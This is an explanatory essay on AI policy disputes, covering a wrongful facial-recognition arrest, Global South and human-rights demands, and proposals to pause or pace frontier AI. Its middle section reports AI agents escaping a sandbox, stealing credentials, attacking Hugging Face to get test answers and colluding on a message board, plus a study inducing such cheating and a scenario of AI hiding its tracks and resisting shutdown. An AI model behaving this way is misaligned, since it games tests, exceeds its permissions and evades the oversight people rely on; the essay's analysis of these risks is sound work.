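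In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview by Satyanarayana (2026), Gebru, the founder of DAIR, called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and wanted its funding to come from sources other than corporations and the military. She doesn't reject the technology itself, and she praised Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand company that builds tools for reviving a language.

### The arrest of Angela Lipps

One American case illustrates how much each demand could achieve. Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother of five from Tennessee, says in a lawsuit that she had never been to North Dakota when a detective there sought a warrant for her arrest. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) describes her complaint, the source of most of the details below.

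A woman had used a fake ID in a series of bank thefts around Fargo, and surveillance cameras had filmed her. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the fake ID through face recognition software, which returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, then asked for the warrant. Lipps alleges that Heck did not investigate properly, although her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video.

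Police arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, though the match may not account for all of that time, because alleged probation violations from an unrelated case had to be resolved before her extradition. In North Dakota the court set bond at $100,000, which she could not pay. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts. She left jail on Christmas Eve after nearly six months, having lost her home, her car and other belongings.

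Police have acknowledged investigative errors, Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million. She has not sued the company that made the software, and no court has yet awarded her anything.

A bias audit would probably not have helped. The software searched for the face on a fake ID, which may not have been the face of the person carrying it, so even a perfect program could have sent the police to the wrong woman. The worst mistake came afterwards, when nobody checked whether Lipps matched the video.

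A ban on police face recognition would have prevented the arrest if it had covered West Fargo. With a ban in Fargo alone, the city's detectives could still have received the lead from West Fargo police. This gives the New York campaigners good reason to pursue a state ban as well as a city one.

A rule requiring police to corroborate a match would also have worked if they had followed it, but Osorio's experience suggests they might not have. According to his complaint, his local police department already treated matches only as leads, and a detective arrested him anyway. A New Jersey bill described by ID Tech would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. That limit is more promising because a judge must approve a warrant.

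Existing law did not prevent the harm to Lipps. Rulings like Meredith's may make other detectives more careful, though a Kentucky trial judge cannot bind courts in North Dakota. An impact assessment might have revealed the poor training and supervision that Lipps alleges, but it would have helped only if the department had been willing to act on it. Workers' rights over AI have no bearing on the case.

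Such arrests may be rare relative to the number of searches. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, while New York's police alone ran more than 22,000 searches between 2016 and 2019. But the known cases include only people who learned that software was involved and cleared their names. A defendant who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would probably never be counted.

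### Demands from the Global South and human-rights groups

Most of this camp's best-known figures work in the United States, but the camp extends well beyond it, and its priorities vary by location.

In July 2026 two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, they argued in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*. Poorer countries supply minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour without much say over the result. The coalitions made five demands:

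- An end to "AI extractivism", their term for this arrangement.
- International cooperation under "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate treaties by which all countries share a duty and richer ones carry more of it.
- Action against corporate impunity throughout the supply chains for data and AI.
- Rules on data that distribute its benefits fairly between countries.
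- Investment in publicly owned computing power around the world.

These coalitions demand public computing power, which separates them from advocates who would refuse AI. The coalitions object to who owns the technology and who pays for it, and they want the South to lead in building an alternative. An American campaigner who thinks large-scale AI was a mistake from the start cannot easily agree.

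Eighty organisations and individuals endorsed the October 2026 human-rights letter from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies as well as rights groups. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, they welcome the growing concern about AI risk, even from company leaders, so long as it does not displace concern about harms that researchers have documented for years. These harms include biased outputs, exploitation of data workers, environmental damage and surveillance.

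The signatories want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law. They want companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which amounts to demanding impact assessments, because the principles call for businesses to identify their effects on people's rights and act on what they find. They also insist that urgency does not justify excluding the public from lawmaking.

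They reject a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator in favour of several overlapping initiatives. Their caution is understandable, since companies could capture a powerful global regulator or governments could abuse it. But their position puts them at odds with anyone who thinks only one binding agreement could restrain the most powerful developers.

### Reform or refusal

The camp disagrees most deeply over whether a harmful system needs better rules or should not exist. In June 2026, British digital-rights groups sent the Home Office the "minimum, necessary" protections they wanted in a planned law on police face recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). EFF goes further, arguing in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) that the technology is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate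 or not".

Reformers can point to *Gender Shades*, which led three companies to reduce their errors within about a year. Bans on police face recognition remain rare, and people in places without one still need protection. Some reformers also think certain uses are worth keeping. A hospital that uses AI to read scans, for example, may need an audit much more than a ban.

Those who favour refusal answer that a successful audit can make matters worse. Once a company fixes the errors that the auditors found, it has a better surveillance product and can cite the audit as evidence of good behaviour. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) warns people who seek accountability against "decoys" and describes AI as a project through which its funders and developers sustain networks of power and wealth. AI Now makes a similar complaint about its own field. It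 argues that talk of "technically framed bias" is as disconnected from most people's lives as talk of extinction, and that debates over whether a single application is good or bad leave the companies' power untouched.

Most of this disagreement is about different systems, so it need not lead to conflict. A legislature can ban live face recognition, require audits of hiring software and leave medical scans to existing regulators. Someone who accepts that harm depends on how a system is used can support all three.

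The two demands do conflict over a single use in a single place, though, because the police cannot both operate a camera network under safeguards and be forbidden to operate it. Campaigners can postpone the choice by asking for a halt until safeguards exist, but the halt ends once they do. If the Home Office adopts the groups' minimum protections, British police will gain clearer legal authority to use a technology that many campaigners want abolished. If the groups refuse to take part, officials may write a weaker law without them.

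## What do researchers worried about extinction want, and where do they split?

Deployment-harm advocates can name people whom AI has already hurt, such as Angela Lipps. Extinction-focused researchers have no such victims for the event they fear most, so their case rests on an argument about where present trends lead:

- The capabilities of AI are growing quickly, and AI now does much of the work of improving them.
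- Methods for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and for checking that it does, are falling behind.
- People could not correct a sufficiently capable system whose goals differed from theirs.
- Companies therefore have to solve the problem during development, because by the time of release it may be too late.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had contributed more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier (Quartz, 2026). When AI helps to build better AI, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this process has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), posted on 12 September, he warned that it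 could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI.

The amount of code a company merges is a poor measure of its progress, though. A company can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many ways to improve a model, because somebody still has to choose the experiments, and experiments use scarce computing power. Anthropic surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, but people easily misjudge their own productivity. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei concedes that AI cannot yet build its successor without human help.

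The argument still holds if capabilities grow steadily instead of explosively, because dangerous systems will still arrive, only later, and people will have to control them. The objection does weaken the claim that governments must act within months. Häggström thinks uncertainty about timing is itself a reason to stop. He compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who does not know where the edge is. But the comparison assumes that there is a canyon, and the growth of capabilities alone cannot establish that.

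### Is control falling behind?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, had escaped from a sandbox, a closed testing environment. They found a previously unknown vulnerability, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unplanned message board. About 700 joined the attack, according to Vonk (2026) in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*.

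Anthropic researchers produced similar behaviour on purpose by training a model on 80 real training environments with known loopholes, according to Vonk. By the end, 40% of the model's attempts involved some form of cheating. In simulated tests it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked another organisation's systems to get an answer key. Because the researchers chose environments with loopholes, the study shows that flawed training can cause this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training does. Still, Anthropic blames some of its recent incidents partly on broken environments that its filters missed.

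OpenAI competes on scale, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the intended goals) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

Amodei accepts that control lags but thinks careful companies can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards handle most of the problems with today's systems. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

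A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes points out that developers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. If the AI can tell it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

### Could people correct a system that went wrong?

So far, people have been able to stop the systems involved. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. The extinction-focused researchers worry about more capable systems. A system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve the goal if it is switched off. A capable enough system might hide its resistance until it no longer needed human cooperation.

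Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes how AI could cause human extinction. In his scenario, AIs learn to hide their tracks, copy themselves and increase their own intelligence. They become as skilled at biological attack as they already are at hacking, and eventually run automated factories that spread until they crush humanity. Mowshowitz reproduces his comments in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

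Amodei's forecast is more modest. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Humanity would survive that, and extinction would require more of the steps Soares describes, most of which nobody can safely test.

Amodei has also challenged the reasoning behind the grimmer forecasts. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he accused pessimists of tacitly assuming that powerful AI would pursue one narrow goal with total focus. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about the essay, replied that a system could have complicated preferences and still pursue them ruthlessly, and that the pessimists had argued for this conclusion at length rather than assuming it. Amodei's own account of the Hugging Face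 attack gives the pessimists some support, since he calls the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

Some researchers also hope that trustworthy AI will defend people against dangerous AI. This defense fails if the defending AI cooperates with the AI it is meant to stop, and OpenAI's agents began cooperating with each other without being told to. But OpenAI built all of those agents, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rival companies' models would treat each other.

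Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Soares describes experts as split between those who put the risk of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%. He remarks that engineers with a similar disagreement about a bridge would close it immediately. Even a 2% risk is far more than any regulator would accept from an aircraft. The dispute between 2% and 90% therefore matters less for whether to restrain AI than for how much of its benefit to give up.

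### Why development and not release?

The stronger of the two models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a law with duties that began at release would not have covered it. Alex Amadori of ControlAI, a campaign group, argues more generally that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI, not its deployment, and do so globally. He was criticising an earlier Amodei essay, which he thought failed to deal with catastrophic risks at all.

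One objection to a pause is that nobody can learn to control a system without building it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

That objection is much weaker now. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and if he is right, researchers could study them for years without building anything stronger. Someone who wants to keep building needs a different reason, and Amodei's main one is that authoritarian states would not stop.

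Development is also harder to police than release, because releases are public while training happens in private data centres in several countries. Extinction-focused researchers are divided among at least three answers to this problem.

### Prohibition by treaty

MIRI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international ban on developing superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 computing operations, less than a tenth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 took. Governments would track AI chips, verify how their owners use them and outlaw research aimed at superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. The ban would last until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. The researchers concede that the political will for this does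 not yet exist.

PauseAI, a volunteer protest movement, wants a halt to training the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It proposes a treaty and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. National governments would first license developers and ban specific dangers, such as AI that improves AI or can break out of its environment. An international system would follow. Unlike MIRI's and PauseAI's plans, ControlAI's has a time limit. Twenty years may be enough to build institutions, but nobody knows whether it is enough to solve alignment.

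Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one against MIRI's draft treaty, which would also bind China and so give neither country an advantage, provided each could catch the other cheating. Inspection would be easier because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But better algorithms achieve more with the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computation to maintain the same protection.

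Others fear the body that would enforce a ban. Mowshowitz mentions opponents who see "international tyranny" in even the groundwork for an agreement. The human-rights groups that wrote against a single global regulator in October 2026 had a related worry. Proponents of a ban have to show that a body strong enough to stop every laboratory would not abuse its power, and their case for this is still weak.

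### Pacing

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

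The signatories are a small part of the workforce. One tally quoted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn staff counts, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some other employees may have kept quiet out of caution, since 267 of the original signatories withheld their names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*).

The signatories turned to the government because competition makes it hard to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each still does better by racing, whether or not the other slows, so both race and end up with the outcome neither prefers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*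 (2025) treats safety as the same kind of collective action problem. A government that can verify and punish racing weakens the incentive to race. Without the government's help, an agreement between competitors to slow their products could also break antitrust law.

Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares AI development to a car going 65 miles an hour. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car to 10,000. Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and adds that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to, because the opponents don't expect such a sharp acceleration.

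Amodei's September essay turned the general request into a plan with three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
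- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. His November follow-up proposes five principles for American law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. They include risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and testers with the power to block both release and internal training. He also wants a "speed limit", a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Under another principle, companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless the models' safety had improved to match.

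Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, and it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

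### Binding standards before release

Others in this camp want proof that powerful models are safe before they are released, as Haidt wants for children's products. Independent experts would have to accept the proof, as with a new drug. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, favours this approach. He would allow powerful AI that people can control, but would withhold approval from superintelligence until someone could show that it met the standard, which may never happen.

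OpenAI supports a less demanding version. Its federal framework would include common testing, independent assessment and clear rules for reporting incidents, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Since August the American government has run a security review of advanced models before release, but companies take part voluntarily.

The demands differ most in what would start and end the restraint.

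| Demand | Trigger | Duration | Enforcer | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations | Indefinite | Coalition led by the US and China | Development can proceed without catastrophic risk |
| PauseAI's treaty | Training of the most powerful general models | Indefinite | Governments and an international agency | Safe methods and democratic control |
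| ControlAI's plan | Work towards superintelligence | 20 years | National regulators, then an international system | Stable institutions and a science of controllable AI |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Not specified | Not specified | International effort with US support | Not specified |
| Amodei's speed limit | A significantly more capable frontier model | 60–90 days at first | A qualified agency | The period ends, unless the agency extends it |
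| Amodei's thresholds | Capabilities outgrow safety and security | Until safety catches up | Not settled | Matching gains in safety and security |
| Standards before release | A company wants to release a model | Until the model passes | Government or licensed testers | The model meets the standard |

Amodei's speed limit expires on a set date even if no one has learned anything by then, so its value depends on the agency's willingness to extend it. The thresholds are more demanding, because if safety research stalled, they could block more capable models for years and amount to a ban. A strict enough standard for release could block products in a similar way, but a company could keep training models and using them internally unless the law also covered those stages.

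"Pacing the Frontier" leaves open when to slow down. This helped its organisers collect signatures, because people who disagreed about timing could all support preparing for a slowdown. Soares objects to this vagueness. He thinks "emerging risks" could mean either AIs escaping their sandboxes today or the end of humanity, and he doubts that security measures or oversight would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks Soares is too harsh and defends the ambiguity as deliberate.

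### Does Tegmark's division still fit?

In 2025 Tegmark divided people who identify with AI safety into two groups. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", reasoning that someone will build it anyway, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B does not want to race. He said Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards. He invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition, but none signed.

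Tegmark's account of what people want still fits Amodei fairly well. Amodei rejects a pause and fears that authoritarian states will build AI first. He also thinks Anthropic has more influence on other companies' safety practices when it leads. He denies that this "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence anyway and is drawing others into both races.

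The account of policy is out of date. Amodei now wants binding law, with testers who can stop internal training. He also wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. OpenAI also asks for mandatory national requirements. The change has been quick, since Amodei still called even a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026.

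A person's employer also doesn't reliably predict their camp, as Tegmark acknowledged. Among the OpenAI employees who signed in July, Micah Carroll wrote that the world might urgently need an indefinite ban on AI development, while another, posting as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight against a permanent pause. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

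Amodei and Häggström both accept that superintelligence could be catastrophic, but they disagree about when a developer should stop and whether it should do so alone. Amodei would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he wants longer delays only if competitors face them too. Häggström thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever rivals do.

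### Reactions to Amodei's essay

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay within hours, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. Altman said that AI should advance more slowly than it otherwise could, but that pacing does not mean stopping. Earlier in September, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI had called on companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately.

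Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies train on, had publicly opposed slowing down. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen" and said he wanted America to keep its lead over China.

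Amodei also wants to protect that lead, but his position has drawn a different criticism. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts that a Chinese lead would be dangerous without showing how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Bauschard also asks why the United States would be able to control an AI powerful enough to make such an advantage decisive. That question is a serious difficulty for Amodei because his own essay warns in detail about companies losing control of their systems.

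Other critics distrust the source of the proposals. Trent says that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat", protecting a business from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but notes that every proposal benefits Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. He concentrates on the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs, and he expects companies to capture the evaluators as Enron captured its auditor.

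The programmer Robert O'Callahan, one of the July signatories, answers that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) suspects that people look for ulterior motives partly because the alternative is frightening. Anthropic gave something up by delaying, which counts against the idea that its caution is only advertising. Sincerity does not resolve Karpf's objection, though, since a sincere company can still write rules that suit it. Anthropic chooses its evaluators, writes their contract and may redact sensitive material, though Vonk reports that it cannot remove a finding for being unfavourable. The best way to address Karpf's objection is a law that lets the government choose the evaluators and set their terms. Amodei has moved in that direction by including embedded evaluators in his legislative proposals.

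Häggström thinks Anthropic gives up too little. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that a system nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away. A 14-day wait for each generation would then delay it by 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop on its own and tell the public why, a proposal known as SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"). The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it in reply.

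Anthropic had said in June that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed. The leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic stopped alone, the direct delay would probably be short. Most of the benefit would have to come from governments seeing a leading company leave the race and deciding to restrain the others.

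## Does warning about extinction distract from present harms?

Many deployment-harm advocates object to the debate over pausing and pacing itself. They say that talk of extinction draws attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people AI is already hurting, and that such talk benefits the companies building AI. This objection is older than ChatGPT but became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023.

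### The quarrel of 2023 and its return

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the pause did not cover the use of systems already on the market. A company could therefore have complied fully and kept selling every product that the deployment-harm advocates objected to.

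The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose four listed authors, including Gebru and Bender, replied on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

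One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

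The heads of leading laboratories joined in on 30 May, signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton among the more than 350 signatories. Critics now had to explain why executives would call their own products potentially lethal. Nature's June editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also said this portrayal lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

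The same argument returned in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slowdown. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that regardless of what they believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) after Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic employee, told the television journalist that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought part of his account was true, but he believes that a constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real harms worse.

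The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms means that, without the warnings, those harms would have received more attention, money or legislative time. The charge that companies benefit from the warnings is separate, because a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true.

### Attention

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a careful version of the claim, that focusing on a rogue superintelligence "could distract regulators, the public and other AI researchers" from dangers such as mass surveillance and military misuse. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part about the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

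The study consisted of three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total and with hypotheses registered in advance. The first enrolled 3,000 Americans, the second 3,000 people split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, all on one theme: AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how significant it would be.

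Reading the extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right, they should also have rated immediate harms lower.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Scale | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | +0.18 | 1–5 | below 0.01 |
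| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.12 | 1–5 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | +0.14 | 1–10 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | +0.36 | 1–10 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | +0.07 | 1–10 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they occur | Second | −0.42 | 1–10 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | Third | +0.11 | 1–10 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses in the study. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Only one change meets that threshold, and it counts against the distraction argument, because reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, but it just misses the threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose result makes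 a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

The paper's title is still stronger than its evidence. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions immediately, whereas the critics' complaint is about years of coverage. Readers can also worry about two things at once, while editors have limited space and must choose which stories to run. The experiments make it hard to argue that extinction stories make the public less concerned about other harms, but they do not show whether those stories reduce news coverage of other harms.

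Events since 2023 are a cruder test. Lennard finds it suspicious that executives' warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against AI's existing harms. She cites mass opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms. But that opposition grew during three years in which extinction was a regular subject of public debate. The warnings did not prevent it, though it might have grown faster without them.

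### Money

Research on extinction has rich backers. The Center for AI Safety, which released the May 2023 statement, says it gets over 90% of its funding from Open Philanthropy, according to VentureBeat's *Top AI researcher dismisses AI extinction fears, challenges hero scientist narrative*. AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, made the fullest case that this money distorts priorities. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million.

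Whether that spending takes money from work on AI's present harms depends on where it would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, are prominent in effective altruism. If extinction had never worried them, they might have funded malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software. Government money is a better example for the critics, because the British-led Alignment Project draws partly on public funds, which a government could spend on inspecting its own welfare software. However, Loi and colleagues do not name a programme that lost its budget this way.

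Their deeper objection is to the reasoning behind longtermism, which they define as the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Longtermists often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose a donor expects 10^16 people to live in the future. A grant that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then save ten million lives on average, more than any hospital could.

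Loi and colleagues call this false precision. The probability of heads comes from tossing a coin many times, but the probability of an AI catastrophe comes from asking experts about something that has never happened. The calculation also leaves out rights that nobody may trade away, and it gives more weight to dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. Their counterexample is that human rights violations could erode democracy, which would weaken countries' ability to coordinate and leave them helpless against existential threats. They conclude that the two perspectives will remain in conflict because "one framework is designed to override the other".

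This objection is strong against donors who reason that way, but weaker against the extinction-focused researchers of 2026, many of whom expect the danger within years. At a 2% risk, the lowest estimate that Nate Soares attributes to experts, the expected toll among the eight billion people now alive is 160 million. That answers the complaint about imaginary descendants, but the 2% is still an opinion, so the complaint about false precision still applies.

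Loi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. That description fits people who want to build it first because someone else will, but not the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or PauseAI, which campaign for treaties because they think governments can prevent it.

AlgorithmWatch does not dismiss long-term risk and says it is open to forecasting and other quantitative methods, but it wants them to serve work on concrete problems. In one project, it examined the safeguards that AI companies had built against election misinformation and found that they did not reliably recognise or protect regional candidates in Germany. A donor would not find that problem by multiplying probabilities by future lives.

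### Lawmakers' time

Distraction is most plausible in legislatures, because their time is limited. Warnings about extinction reached the top of government in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* notes that extinction came up in the White House, in 10 Downing Street and in a speech by the European Parliament's president, all before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the March pause letter, by then signed by more than 30,000 people, with starting the global conversation about AI risk.

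Loi and colleagues trace one route by which the idea reached Congress. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's "Insight Forums" on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. This shows that the funder had access, which is a fair concern in itself. To show that the senators were distracted, one would need to know what they dropped from their agenda as a result.

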